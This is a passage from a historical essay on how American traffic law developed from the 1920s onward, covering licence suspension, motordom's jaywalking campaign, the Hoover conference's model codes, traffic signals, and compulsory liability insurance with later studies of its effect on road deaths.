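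Suspension also suited motoring groups politically. Pinski writes that they promoted it in the early years as the way to deal with dangerous drivers, which let them blame the danger of cars on a reckless minority. Most motorists could then keep driving much as before, without slower cars or redesigned streets.

California soon used the driver's licence for other purposes. As early as 1929, the state was suspending the licences of drivers who failed to pay a court judgment over a car accident. Drivers with low incomes challenged this almost immediately as discrimination against people who could not pay, but the courts ruled against them. In a series of decisions in the late 1920s and early 1930s, California judges increasingly treated driving as a privilege and allowed suspensions that served any legitimate interest of the state.

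That reasoning did not limit the purposes for which a state could withdraw the privilege of driving. A state could do so to collect money as well as to protect other road users, and the threat became stronger as more adults needed to drive. Someone who lost a licence in 1910 could often take a streetcar, but someone in a later suburb with few buses might have no way to get to work. Legislators had a penalty that frightened almost everyone and needed no new enforcement agency, and they applied it to unpaid traffic fines and child support, among other things.

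Pinski argues that this created two systems. Under the first, most drivers take a test, renew the licence now and then, and otherwise have little contact with the state. The second mainly affects people who owe money and can't pay it. If their licences are suspended, they can lose the jobs they need to pay the debt, and if they drive anyway and the police stop them, they face new fines or jail. Minority drivers were affected more, because the police were more likely to stop them and the courts were more likely to punish them.

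Low-income drivers sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles again in 2016, this time with help from nonprofit law firms. The following year the legislature ended suspensions for unpaid traffic fines. Civil-rights lawyers led the case for change, and the motoring groups that had promoted suspension in the 1920s took little part. When Pinski finished her study in 2022, California and most other states were still suspending licences for reasons unrelated to driving.

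## National codes, road signs and the car industry, 1924 to 1935

The driver's licence act was one of three model laws that the Hoover conference offered the states in 1926. The committee that prepared them thought all three were necessary but considered the act on how people should drive the most urgent. According to the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, the committee kept the acts separate so that a state could pass the driving act without the other two.

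*The Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance*, Stark's article of November 1928, describes a friend's drive from Washington to New York to show why drivers wanted uniform rules. The friend knew the Washington rules well. To turn left there, a driver pulled into the intersection on the far right when the signal showed "Go" and waited for it to change. He tried this in Baltimore, where the streets were too narrow, and was scolded for not being in the centre. In Philadelphia he moved to the centre, but there he should have stopped at the right-hand kerb, short of the intersection, and turned on red. At Fifth Avenue in New York he saw no officer or light, so he edged into fast traffic, and only then learned that he should have been watching a signal two blocks up the avenue.

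Eno's wartime code and the Joint Committee on Uniform Vehicle Laws' *Proposed Uniform Vehicle Law* (1920), which the states received with a request to put as much of it as possible into future laws, both came before Hoover's code. Hoover had more support. His first conference met in 1924, and its eight committees repeatedly raised the conflicts between state laws. The second met in March 1926 with nearly 1,000 delegates, including official delegations from 43 governors, and approved the code after some changes. Hoover told the delegates that traffic had killed 23,900 people the year before (National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, 1926), and that the streets belonged to everyone and "to no one special class".

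### Norton's case against motordom

In *Fighting Traffic*, Peter Norton (2008) argues that one class did take over the streets in these years. Before Americans rebuilt their cities for cars, he argues, they had to change their minds about what a street was for. Several groups were arguing about this in the early 1920s, and the car did badly by all of their standards. Pedestrians and parents asked who was to blame when a car killed a child. Police wanted order and tended to protect old street customs. Street railways, downtown businesses and the engineers they hired wanted efficiency, and a private car used a lot of street to move very few people.

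Motordom at first joined the campaign for efficiency. Car sales then slumped in 1923 and 1924, and the industry began to see crowded streets as a limit on how many cars it could sell. By the middle of the decade it had its own argument, based on freedom. It said that drivers had a right to choose how they travelled, and that if they wanted more road space, the city should supply it, as a shop supplies what its customers want.

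Norton describes a campaign to shape laws, social norms and engineering standards. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, saw the need for it early. He warned his friends that publicity about deaths could lead to almost unbearable restrictions on driving, and he wanted city people to believe that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon".

The best-known part of the campaign concerned the word "jaywalker". It had once meant a person who got in the way of others, including other people on foot. Motordom used it for pedestrians who got in the way of cars. Norton told ITS International that cities had tried banning jaywalking before. Minneapolis and Boston had rules by 1910 but barely enforced them, while Kansas City had a rule in 1912 and enforced it. In 1923 the Automobile Club of Southern California persuaded the Los Angeles police to issue an order against jaywalking and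 put up 60 signs along Broadway.

Pedestrians were then ridiculed for jaywalking. Boy Scouts handed them warning cards, and organisers held mock trials of jaywalkers in public, according to Salon (2015). The carmaker Packard built tombstones for a "Mr. J. Walker". In Buffalo, the National Safety Council staged the arrest of a jaywalker, with handcuffs, in front of beachgoers. The American Automobile Association (AAA), the national federation of motor clubs, paid for safety lessons in schools, and by 1930 it had replaced the local safety councils as the leader in that work. By then people routinely called pedestrians "jaywalkers" for doing things that nobody would have criticised before, as Norton told the University of Virginia (2006).

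It is hard to tell how much the campaign changed behaviour. Americans had about 16 million cars in 1924 and many more by 1931, and an adult who stopped strolling in the roadway may have done so more from fear of the cars than because of the campaign. Norton acknowledges that motorists drove many pedestrians off the roadway by sheer horsepower. Pedestrians also went on ignoring signals that didn't suit them. The campaign probably had more effect on whom people blamed after an accident, since fear of cars could keep a child out of the road but wouldn't persuade the neighbours that a child who was hit was at fault.

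### The 34 members of the 1926 committee

Norton's motordom includes clubs, dealers and manufacturers, which often wanted different things, so motordom could have written the traffic laws without carmakers writing them. The Uniform Vehicle Code is a good test of this because the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety published the names and posts of the members of the committee that produced it. The table sorts all 34 members by their main post.

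| Main post | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bar association leaders and uniform-law commissioners | 5 | Nathan William MacChesney, the chairman |
| State officials | 5 | Connecticut's motor vehicle commissioner |
| City police and traffic officials | 3 | Police chief of Grand Rapids |
| Federal officials | 2 | Chief of the Bureau of Public Roads |
| Motor clubs | 3 | Automobile Club of Missouri |
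| Vehicle makers | 1 | Mack Trucks |
| Taxi companies | 1 | Yellow Cab, Pittsburgh |
| Electric railways | 2 | Union Traction Company of Indiana |
| Railway unions | 1 | Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers |
| Insurers | 2 | Lumbermen's Mutual Casualty |
| Safety organisations | 2 | National Safety Council |
| Publishers and editors | 3 | *Scientific American* |
| Standards bodies and universities | 2 | A psychologist at Johns Hopkins |
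| No post given | 2 | Two women, listed by home town |

D. C. Fenner of Mack Trucks was the only member who worked for a vehicle maker. He and the three motor club men gave motordom 4 of the 34 seats, or 12 per cent. Counting the taxi company and David Beecroft, whose firm published motor-trade magazines, would bring the total to six. Ten members were public officials.

The clubs had more influence than a count of their three seats would indicate, because one of their men, J. Allen Davis, was the committee's legislative draftsman. Davis was associate counsel of the Automobile Club of Southern California, which had put up the jaywalking signs on Broadway. He was already drafting a vehicle law for the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of lawyers that writes model statutes for the states. Gurney Newlin, another Los Angeles lawyer, chaired the commissioners' committee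 on that law and also sat on Hoover's committee. The new code drew on both the commissioners' draft and existing state laws, so Davis was partly revising his own work.

Carmakers had influence in other ways. Their trade association, the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, was one of ten organisations that helped to organise and finance the conference. The AAA was another, but the ten also included two associations of insurers and groups representing the steam railways, the electric railways and the taxicab owners. George M. Graham, vice-president of the Chandler Motor Car Company, chaired the committee on public relations. Hoover explained in his 1926 address that the first conference had enlarged this committee and made it the steering committee, to set up new committees for the second. Graham was therefore well placed to influence which questions the conference took up.

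The text does not seem written to suit carmakers. It required adequate brakes, mirrors and headlamps that did not dazzle, and let each state's vehicle department add to the equipment rules. It set speed limits of 15 miles an hour in congested districts, 20 in residential ones and 35 in open country. These limits were less strict than they look, because a driver who exceeded them was only presumed to be breaking the law and could try to show that the speed was reasonable in the conditions. Local authorities could also raise the limits on properly safeguarded through roads.

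Four years later a successor committee recommended allowing higher speeds on highways in good conditions, because cars and roads had improved. In return, it wanted stricter safeguards for bad conditions. The revision moved toward the position of motordom, which had been calling low limits an attack on freedom, but state highway engineers could have reached the same view on their own.

Carmakers did not write the state code, if "write" means "draft", but they helped to pay for the work and to steer it. A motor club's lawyer drafted the text, a committee made up mostly of people from outside the motor business reviewed it, and state legislatures decided whether to make it law.

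### A city ordinance from Los Angeles

Norton has a stronger case on the rules for city streets. In an article for Planetizen (2024), he traces them to Paul Hoffman, the country's most successful Studebaker dealer and chair of the Los Angeles Traffic Commission. The commission was a group of businessmen with good connections on the city council, though its name suggests a public body. Hoffman wanted a traffic ordinance that favoured his customers and knew that one written by a car dealer would look bad. In July 1924 he hired Miller McClintock, a 30-year-old English teacher who was writing a Harvard doctoral thesis on city traffic. Hoffman was frank about his motives in 1956, when he told young traffic professionals, "I was in the automobile business in Los Angeles."

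McClintock delivered the draft on 8 October 1924, and a revised version took effect on 24 January 1925. It described roadways, except at crosswalks and safety zones, as "primarily intended for the use of vehicles and street cars". The wording is close to what Eno had written for the New York police in 1909, so the idea had not come from the car industry. But Eno had asked pedestrians to cross with care, whereas the Los Angeles ordinance made it illegal to cross a street in a business district except at a crosswalk.

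Studebaker made Hoffman a vice-president. It also endowed a national institute for traffic research and put McClintock in charge, which gave the young profession of traffic engineering a base funded by a carmaker. Meanwhile, McClintock and California's two big motor clubs turned the ordinance into a standard text for the whole state.

The Hoover conference set up its own committee on city ordinances in July 1927. William E. Metzger of Detroit chaired it, and Stark, of the US Chamber of Commerce, was its secretary. Norton describes Metzger as a Cadillac salesman, and by 1930 he was also a director of the AAA. The committee sent a first draft to officials and citizens' groups nationwide, revised it at a three-day meeting in July 1928, and sent it out again. Stark reported almost no criticism, and several big-city police officials had been willing to accept the first version unchanged.

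Norton says the committee adapted the Los Angeles ordinance. *City Traffic*, a 1929 newspaper article in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, supports him. It reports that the model's eight main recommendations closely matched the Los Angeles rules, and that more than 60 Californian cities had adopted a uniform ordinance based on those rules. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's revised *Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance* (1930) credits broader sources, including a study of the ordinances of a hundred cities and towns and the model ordinances of several states. The two accounts could both be true, because the same page acknowledges that the Automobile Club of Southern California did a substantial share of the staff work on the ordinance and the code, and its staff would naturally have started from the text they knew.

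Metzger also chaired the larger committee that revised the ordinance in 1929 and 1930. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Uniform Traffic Regulation* (1930) lists 130 members, with Davis again as draftsman and McClintock among them. Judging by their posts, 22 belonged to motordom:

| Part of motordom | Members |
|---|---|
| Motor clubs, including Metzger | 13 |
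| Car dealers and their associations | 5 |
| Vehicle makers (General Motors, Packard, Mack) | 3 |
| National Automobile Chamber of Commerce | 1 |

That is 17 per cent, a larger share than in 1926 but far from a majority. The others included police officers, judges, highway engineers, insurers, trade unionists and many street railway managers.

Norton argues that motordom used the Commerce Department as an intermediary, much as Hoffman had used McClintock. This fits the chairman and the staff work better than the rest of the membership. Street railways were losing passengers to cars and had no reason to act as a front for people who sold cars. They also benefited from the ordinance, which required drivers to clear the tracks when a streetcar signalled and, unless there was a safety zone, to stop behind a streetcar while passengers got on and off. Some cities without safety zones let drivers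 pass a stopped streetcar at a supposedly safe distance. The committee did not allow this because it thought drivers generally kept neither a safe distance nor a safe speed.

The railways and the motor clubs could agree on pedestrians, however. Norton notes that street railways sometimes wanted stricter control of people on foot, who delayed streetcars as well as cars. Neither committee list includes a pedestrian organisation. Safety reformers and officials might speak up for pedestrians, but nobody represented them as Davis represented a motor club.

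The directors of the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, the carmakers' trade association, endorsed the finished Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance on 6 September 1928 and urged every municipality to adopt it. The chamber's short pamphlet, *25 High Points of the Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance*, summarised the ordinance and offered the full text free of charge. A town with no traffic engineer could send for a complete traffic law and fill in its own name.

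### What the ordinance required of pedestrians

By Stark's figures, about two-thirds of the people killed in traffic were pedestrians. The ordinance gave pedestrians the right of way on any crosswalk that had neither a signal nor an officer. The extension of the pavement across an intersection counted as a crosswalk even if nobody had painted it. Stark wrote that a pedestrian there should not have to "jump, sidestep or sprint". If one driver stopped to let someone cross, drivers behind could not overtake.

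At signals, a pedestrian who started on green could finish crossing even if the light changed, and had priority over turning cars. Away from crosswalks, pedestrians had to give way to vehicles. Stark described the crosswalk rights as concessions in return for a rule that pedestrians in areas with signals could cross only at crosswalks.

Suppose a car hits a woman crossing in the middle of a block, far from any signal. Bruce Cobb, the New York magistrate who defended pedestrians in 1919, would have held the driver responsible for her safety. Under the model ordinance she had a duty to give way, so the driver's lawyer could argue that she had broken the law. In most states at that time, injured people could recover nothing if their own negligence had contributed to the accident, so she might lose her whole claim. But she could respond that the ordinance also required both drivers and pedestrians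 to take due care, so a driver who saw her in time to stop could not simply keep going.

The committee was less sure whether pedestrians should have to obey traffic lights, so it offered cities two versions of the rule. In one, a pedestrian could cross against the light but had to yield to vehicles with the green. In the other, pedestrians had to obey the signal as drivers did. By October 1930 the ban on crossing between signals appeared only in the second version, which the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety recommended for cities where public opinion would support it. The national model was milder than the Los Angeles ordinance, probably because the committee remembered what had happened to police who tried to enforce such rules without public support.

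Even the milder version changed the law in many places. In Chicago in 1926, according to a traffic survey, pedestrians could legally use any part of any roadway at any time. The model ordinance also restricted roller skates and coasters and banned standing in the roadway to ask for a lift. These provisions fit Norton's claim that the main purpose of the street changed in the 1920s.

### Uniform state laws instead of a federal law

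Some people wanted Congress to settle the matter, arguing that only a national law would make the rules identical everywhere. Hoover disagreed at the 1926 conference. He called traffic "intellectually an interstate problem" but thought the states had to solve it by acting together. The conference thought the federal government should collect the best experience from each part of the country and share it with the rest.

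After the conference approved the model code, the uniform-law commissioners and the American Bar Association endorsed it, which reassured legislators that the drafting was sound. Each legislature then debated its own bill and could change it. Pennsylvania passed a vehicle code based on the model in 1927 and later amended it to suit what its governor called the state's particular conditions. Minnesota adopted parts of the driving act the same year. Delaware followed in 1929 after pressure from safety groups, car sellers and its licensing officials.

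By April 1930, about half the states had adopted the code or revised their laws on its basis. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety put the figure at 34 of the 48 states by about 1932, in a pamphlet in which it also called the state of traffic regulation "chaotic". The count was generous because it included states that had adopted all or a substantial part of the code and states that had only brought their existing laws into harmony with it. Fewer than half of the states examined all new drivers at that time, so many of the 34 must have left out or weakened the licence act.

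States did begin to adopt the model more faithfully, and those that revised their laws in 1931 followed its wording very closely. By then, many of the city ordinance's provisions had moved into the state code, and a legislature could use them to change the rules in all its cities at once. New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin had already put most of the ordinance into state law. Planetizen counts only 23 cities outside California that had adopted all or part of it by late 1930, so those three legislatures may well have done more for uniformity than all 23 city councils.

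Voluntary adoption was slow, and it left each state free to keep a bad rule. But it let the conference learn from the states that adopted its rules first. Before the 1930 revision, its staff summarized the traffic laws of every state and the ordinances of many cities that had used the model, and the committee reviewed the criticisms received since the texts were first published. A federal statute would have given drivers one set of rules sooner, but left fewer places to try different rules.

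The committee had to make some choices before there was clear evidence, including whether to allow overtaking on the right. City drivers did it all the time, and several members wanted to legalise it because it did not seem to cause accidents. The majority refused, because a driver on a two-lane road who heard a horn behind was supposed to move to the right, into the path of a car overtaking on that side. The committee left the subject out of the ordinance and suggested marking lanes on wide streets, where each line of cars could go at its own speed.

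It also rewrote the rule for two cars meeting at an intersection. The car that entered first had priority, and the driver on the left had to yield only if both entered together. Stark expected this to stop drivers on the right from speeding up to claim a priority they did not yet have. The drafters were following the courts, which had generally been deciding such cases in favour of the first car, whatever the local rule said.

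### Signs and signals

Engineers and highway officials did most of the work on signs. In 1923, state highway departments in the Mississippi Valley agreed on a scheme for rural roads that matched a sign's shape to the danger ahead. They used a circle for railway crossings, an octagon for stops and a diamond for other hazards such as curves. In poor light, drivers could recognise the shape before they could read the words. The national association of state highway officials adopted the scheme and published a manual for rural roads in 1927.

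City streets needed signals and painted markings as well. The American Engineering Council, a federation of engineering societies, studied them from 1927 to 1930 at its own expense. W. B. Powell, a consulting engineer, chaired its committee. Stark's committee stayed in close touch with the engineers and used their findings before publication. The third Hoover conference approved the resulting manual, with some amendments, in May 1930. The manual set the technical standards for signs and lights, and the model ordinance gave them legal force.

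The number of colours in a traffic light was a legal question as well as an engineering one. Many cities used only red and green. A car moving at 20 miles an hour covers about 29 feet in a second, so a driver 30 feet from the crossing when the light turns red can't stop in time. These cities therefore had to let some drivers through on red, and the police had to judge who could have stopped. A yellow light between green and red gives drivers who are too close to stop time to clear the crossing, so red can mean stop for everyone.

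The committee recommended three colours for that reason. It wanted yellow only after green, because drivers who saw yellow before green tended to set off early and meet the last of the cross traffic. A green arrow could permit a turn that the main signal otherwise forbade. For cities that insisted on two colours, the committee provided an alternative clause that stated the exception for drivers who could not stop safely.

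The ordinance also banned unofficial signs that looked like official ones or were meant to direct traffic, and the police chief could remove them without notice. Where a rule depended on a sign, the city could not enforce it against a driver if the sign was missing, out of position or too worn for an ordinarily observant person to read.

Until 1935, one manual covered country roads and another covered city streets. That year a joint committee of the state highway officials and the Hoover conference combined them in the first *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*. Later editions still set the standard for American signs, signals and road markings.

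## Liability insurance for drivers, 1897 to the 1950s

A traffic code could help an injured person show that a driver was at fault, but the driver might still be unable to pay. American companies began selling liability insurance to car owners in the late 1890s, and for decades most owners went without it. In 1926, *Compulsory Insurance* in the Southland Times gave an estimate that only a quarter of America's 20 million motor vehicles were insured.

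### Judgments nobody could collect

Pike's 1922 paper for other actuaries, *Some Aspects of the Compulsory Automobile Insurance Movement*, described what happened when a victim won in court and tried to seize the driver's car. The average car lost all its value in about three years, and a forced sale brought in less than the car was worth. Many owners had bought on credit or borrowed against the car. Some registered a sham mortgage on their own car and kept a signed release from it, so there seemed to be nothing to seize.

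Insurance did not always get victims paid, because under most policies until shortly before Pike wrote, the insurer only had to repay what the policyholder had already paid the victim. If a court awarded a pedestrian $3,000 against a bankrupt driver who could not pay, the insurer owed nothing. Pike knew of defendants who borrowed money to pay their victims so that they could claim it back from the insurer.

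Legislators dealt with taxis and buses first. New Jersey began in 1916, and nine other states had followed by 1922, some only for their big cities. New York's 1922 act required an insurance policy or bond of $2,500 for each vehicle carrying paying passengers in its largest cities. The insurer had to pay the victim whether or not the owner could.

### Before or after the accident

Massachusetts took six years to extend this idea to private cars. *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts*, a 1936 study by Blanchard, a professor of insurance at Columbia University, traces the effort to two bills of 1919. The state's attorney general and insurance commissioner recommended compulsory insurance in January 1920. A later commission feared that compulsory insurance might increase injuries and proposed giving victims a claim on the car instead, which by Pike's account would often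 have been worth very little. A legislative committee returned to compulsory insurance in January 1925, and the governor signed the law on 1 May.

Connecticut passed a milder law the same year. It required security, usually an insurance policy, only from drivers who had already been in trouble. Lawyers called this a financial responsibility law. Maine, Minnesota, Rhode Island and Vermont passed similar laws in 1927, and New Hampshire devised its own version. These laws differed mainly in how late the state stepped in. Lott, the president of an insurance company, compared them in a 1928 paper, *Financial Responsibility of Automobile Drivers*, and recommended a further one.

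| Law | Who must show they can pay | When |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Every owner registering a car | Before getting number plates |
| Connecticut | People convicted of certain traffic offences, or involved in an accident with an injury or more than $50 of damage | When the motor vehicle commissioner demands it |
| New Hampshire | A defendant whom the judge considers probably liable | During the lawsuit |
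| Lott's proposal | A driver who has lost in court and not paid | After the judgment |

A driver who failed to comply with any of the last three lost the right to drive. That gave drivers a reason to buy insurance but did little for the person they had already hit. The Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau's *Protection Against the Financially Irresponsible Motorist* (1961) described such laws as giving the irresponsible motorist one "free" accident. A few states later set up funds to pay victims who could not collect, and everyone who registered a vehicle contributed.

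The legislatures of New York and Pennsylvania passed Lott's proposal, but both governors vetoed it. The proposal relied on suspending licences for debt, the penalty that California was using by 1929 and that Pinski criticises, so opponents of compulsory insurance helped to promote it.

### How the Massachusetts law worked

From 1 January 1927, an owner in Massachusetts needed an insurer's certificate to register a car. Constable explains in *Compulsory Automobile Insurance*, a 1927 account for actuaries, that the certificate was part of the registration application and that the insurer sent a duplicate to the Registry of Motor Vehicles. An owner could post a bond or deposit $5,000 instead, but hardly anyone did.

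The policy had to cover at least $5,000 per injured person and $10,000 per accident. If a driver owed one victim $7,000 and another $4,000, a minimum policy would pay them $5,000 and $4,000. The first victim would have to seek the remaining $2,000 from the driver.

The compulsory cover applied only to injuries on Massachusetts public roads, so it did not pay for a damaged car. From 1936 it also excluded guests riding in the insured car. Visitors could drive without it for 30 days a year if their home states treated Massachusetts drivers equally well.

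Within those limits, a Massachusetts insurer had few ways to avoid paying. The standard policy in other states did not apply if, for example, the driver was under 14 or was racing. In Massachusetts the insurer had to pay the victim anyway and could then try to recover the money from the policyholder. The policy also covered anyone driving with the owner's consent.

Insurers could not easily drop a customer either. They had to give 15 days' notice of cancellation instead of the usual five and send a copy to the registry. The owner could then complain to a Board of Appeal made up of the insurance commissioner, the registrar of motor vehicles and the attorney general, or their representatives. The policy stayed in force until the board decided, unless it expired first.

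Owners contested 18,628 cancellations between 1930 and 1935, according to Blanchard. The board upheld the insurer in 37 per cent of cases, and the owner kept the policy in 54 per cent. In about three-quarters of the owners' successes, the insurer had reinstated the policy itself, probably because it expected to lose.

The legislature required owners to insure, but insurers wrote much of the detail. They formed a joint bureau in January 1926 at the commissioner's suggestion, and its committees drafted the policy and the manual for classifying vehicles. The commissioner approved both, but insurers had less success with the price.

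### What the state charged

The law required the commissioner to set premiums for 1927 before any claims had been made under it. In 1924 claims had averaged $16.75 per insured private car, before adding the companies' expenses and profit. The insurers' bureau proposed adding 5 per cent because claims were rising and then 15 per cent for the effect of the new law, which would have raised the figure to $20.23. The commissioner refused both additions and took 5 per cent off the 1924 figure, leaving about $15.91.

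Claims for 1927 came to $18.99 per car, according to figures in Constable's 1929 sequel, *Massachusetts Compulsory Automobile Liability Insurance*. The insurers had guessed about 7 per cent too high and the commissioner about 16 per cent too low.

The first full year of claims also showed how much the risk varied from town to town. Claims averaged $58.93 per private car in Chelsea (just outside Boston), $32.02 in Boston and $11.35 in the most rural of the three rating zones. Car owners in Chelsea and Boston had been paying the same premium. In August 1928 the commissioner, Wesley Monk, told a public hearing that he planned to divide the state into five zones, and newspapers worked out what people in each would pay.

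State and national elections were approaching, and the governor wanted lower rates. Monk resigned on 1 September without setting any. In his letter he complained that "political expediency" had been brought into a mathematical problem. The insurers went to the state's highest court, which ordered the acting commissioner to set rates. He raised them by 27.4 per cent in the zone containing Boston and Chelsea and lowered them in three of the other four.

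State rates remained too low to cover the claims. From 1927 to 1935 the companies' losses were 13 per cent higher than the commissioners had allowed for. This hurt mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, less than other companies because their expenses were lower. The largest mutual regularly paid 20 per cent of the premium back to its customers.

Compulsory insurance produced much better data. Every company reported its premiums and losses on punch cards, and sent in a handwritten card about each claim to help prevent accidents. Because the figures covered nearly every car in the state, actuaries could compare places too small for any one company to judge from its own data.

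Owners of cheap cars had paid lower premiums partly because victims settled for less when they thought the owner was poor. The bureau expected that difference to shrink once everyone knew that every car was insured. In and around Boston in 1927, claims averaged $31.27 for the cheapest class of car and $31.81 for the middle one, so the bureau recommended the same premium for both.

### The case against compulsion

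Carmakers opposed the law. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Compulsory Insurance* (1927) reports that legislators had introduced similar bills in 21 states and that the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce was urging them to wait. The chamber pointed out that nobody knew how many victims went unpaid, and thought $30 a car was probably too much to charge for an unmeasured problem. It also argued that fear of financial loss restrained reckless drivers and that insurance would remove that fear. An extra $30 a year would also have mattered to someone buying a cheap car, though car sales are not among the reported reasons.

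The American Automobile Association made a similar argument about recklessness. It also thought it unfair to charge all motorists for the minority who could not pay for the harm they did. Lott gave the example of Nebraska, where farmers' vehicles made up 40 per cent of the total but were involved in only about 1 per cent of accidents. Nearly all of these farmers could afford to pay damages.

The first Massachusetts rates gave country drivers some reason to agree. Between 1926 and 1927 the premium for the cheapest class of car fell from $41 to $31 in Boston and rose from $14 to $18 in the most rural areas. The state could have charged rural owners less, so the increase was due more to the rates than to compulsory insurance itself.

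Lott opposed the law, even though it forced people to buy insurers' product, because it took away insurers' right to choose their customers. He regarded that right as insurers' main contribution to safety. In May 1927 an insurer cancelled the policy on a butcher's delivery truck that had been in six accidents since the previous August. The owner said he had dismissed the drivers involved, and the Board of Appeal ordered the insurer to keep the policy in force. Lott took this to mean that an owner could go on hiring reckless drivers indefinitely.

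Lott also feared that if compulsion failed, states would set up their own insurance companies. His account of the truck may be accurate despite his business interest, but one case cannot show how often this happened. Blanchard found no figures on the claims of customers whom insurers were forced to keep.

Some safety experts had also preferred licensing to compulsory insurance. According to Lott, the Hoover conference of 1924 entirely rejected compulsory insurance as a safety measure and recommended driver's licences that the state could suspend or revoke. Insurers had seats at the conference and helped to pay for it, so its support for their position was not wholly independent. Suspending a licence might prevent further accidents but, unlike insurance, it did not compensate the victims of earlier ones.

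### More claims and smaller ones

Victims in Massachusetts soon made claims more often. The table uses Blanchard's figures for private cars from 1927 to 1933. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| Change, 1927–33 | Massachusetts | Ten other states |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per insured car | +38.9% | +8.9% |
| Average cost of a claim | −13.9% | +9.9% |
| Cost of claims per car | about +20% | about +20% |

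Blanchard thought the law had probably caused most of the extra claims. Some must have come from people who would not have bothered to pursue a driver with no money before. Others were fraudulent. The compulsory policy did not pay for bent mudguards, and he heard frequent complaints that people invented or exaggerated injuries to cover the repairs. He could not tell how common this was, or whether there was more fraud relative to the amount of insurance available than in other states.

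He had no doubt, though, that the law had secured payment for many victims with just claims who would otherwise have received less or nothing. Lott, who disliked the law, conceded that it had helped victims a little. But both understood that the law helped only people who could prove a driver was legally liable. A pedestrian who was partly at fault, or who had no witness, might still get nothing.

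Few governments copied Massachusetts quickly. Britain did so in the Road Traffic Act 1930, which made insurance for injuries to other people compulsory nationwide. Parliament let private insurers set their own premiums. At first they could also refuse to pay if the policyholder had broken certain policy conditions. Massachusetts had closed this gap from the start, and Parliament narrowed it in 1934.

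Most American states chose financial responsibility laws, and by the mid-1950s more than forty had a version that applied after an accident. New York and North Carolina adopted compulsory insurance later that decade. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) lists only those two states and Massachusetts as having it before 1969. By 1975, 22 states had it, and by 1997, 45 did.

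### Does insurance make drivers careless?

In their argument about recklessness, the carmakers were describing what economists call moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm.

Suppose a driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of injuring someone and owing $5,000, an average cost of $5 a year. Driving more slowly would halve the risk, saving $2.50 a year, but would take extra time that the driver values at $2. An uninsured driver who could afford the $5,000 would slow down. Once insured, the same driver would not, because the $2.50 saving would go to the insurer. A driver with only $500 to lose would not slow down even without insurance, because the saving would be only 25 cents.

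The danger is therefore greatest among people with savings, many of whom already bought insurance voluntarily. Requiring people with almost nothing to lose to buy it should change their driving much less, and those were the drivers whose victims went unpaid. All drivers also have reasons to drive carefully that insurance does not remove, such as fear of being hurt.

An insurer can restore some of the incentive to drive carefully by charging careless drivers more. The Massachusetts commissioner rejected this idea in a December 1934 report because he saw no sign that such schemes had reduced claims in other states. An owner with several accidents therefore paid the same for compulsory cover as a careful neighbour with a similar car.

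Both sides cited road deaths. In 1929 The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, backed a proposal to replace the Massachusetts law with New Hampshire's, where deaths had fallen by 22 per cent while car registrations rose by 20 per cent. But over a longer period, from 1926 to 1935, Blanchard reported that deaths relative to petrol consumption fell by 10 per cent in New Hampshire and 32 per cent in Massachusetts. They also fell by 28 per cent in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania combined, none of which made private owners insure. He concluded that the Massachusetts law had had no visible effect on deaths.

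Cohen and Dehejia compared many more laws, using data for 1970 to 1998 from all 50 states and the District of Columbia. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. In states with only an ordinary fault-based system, making insurance compulsory cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13 per cent. They found no statistically significant change in deaths in their main comparison, or in one limited to a four-year window around each law.

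They then tried to isolate the drivers who bought insurance because of the laws. They used instrumental variables, a method that treats the laws as a natural experiment and attributes the resulting change in deaths to the change in insurance. They estimated that deaths rose by 2 per cent for every percentage point fall in the share of drivers without insurance.

That result is hard to reconcile with the direct comparison. A law that cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points should have raised deaths by nearly 5 per cent, but the main estimate of the law's effect on deaths was slightly negative. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured took more care because they were now breaking the law, but that would affect both estimates. With the same data and controls, the 2 per cent figure would be the law's effect on deaths divided by its effect on uninsured drivers,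 so a fall in both would suggest that insurance saved lives. The two estimates must therefore rest on different years or methods, perhaps because the figures on uninsured drivers begin only in 1976. This makes the 2 per cent figure weak evidence that compulsory insurance increases deaths.

*On the Road Again*, which covers US states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where states had raised the minimum liability cover. That fits moral hazard, but some states may have raised their minimums because serious crashes were becoming more common.

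No-fault laws go further than compulsory insurance by requiring each driver's own insurer to pay for injuries regardless of who caused the accident, and by limiting the right to sue the other driver. Massachusetts adopted the first American no-fault law in 1971, and 16 states had one by 1975. Most introduced compulsory insurance at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) compared no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but kept ordinary lawsuits, and found about 6 per cent more deaths under no-fault. The estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they used a narrower window around each law's adoption.

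Other studies disagree about whether no-fault laws increase road deaths. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, by Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, also found higher death rates under no-fault, using data for 1982 to 1994. *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (2001), a report from the research organisation RAND, covered 1967 to 1989 and found no evidence that the 16 states' laws had raised fatal accident rates. RAND's data have the advantage of including several years before the laws, while most of the no-fault states in the other study had changed their systems before its data began. An increase of 6 per cent is possible, but it would be easy to miss or to mistake for something else, because states were also changing speed limits and drink-driving laws.

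## Safety rules for the car itself, and the record on deaths, 1930s to 1970s

By the early 1930s every American state regulated driving, and Massachusetts also required car owners to carry insurance. The states regulated the car itself more lightly, with equipment laws that covered brakes, lamps and vehicle size, mainly to prevent crashes. Manufacturers decided how well a car protected people in a crash, including whether the steering column collapsed or pierced the driver's chest. They largely kept that freedom until Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966.

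### Drivers, roads or cars

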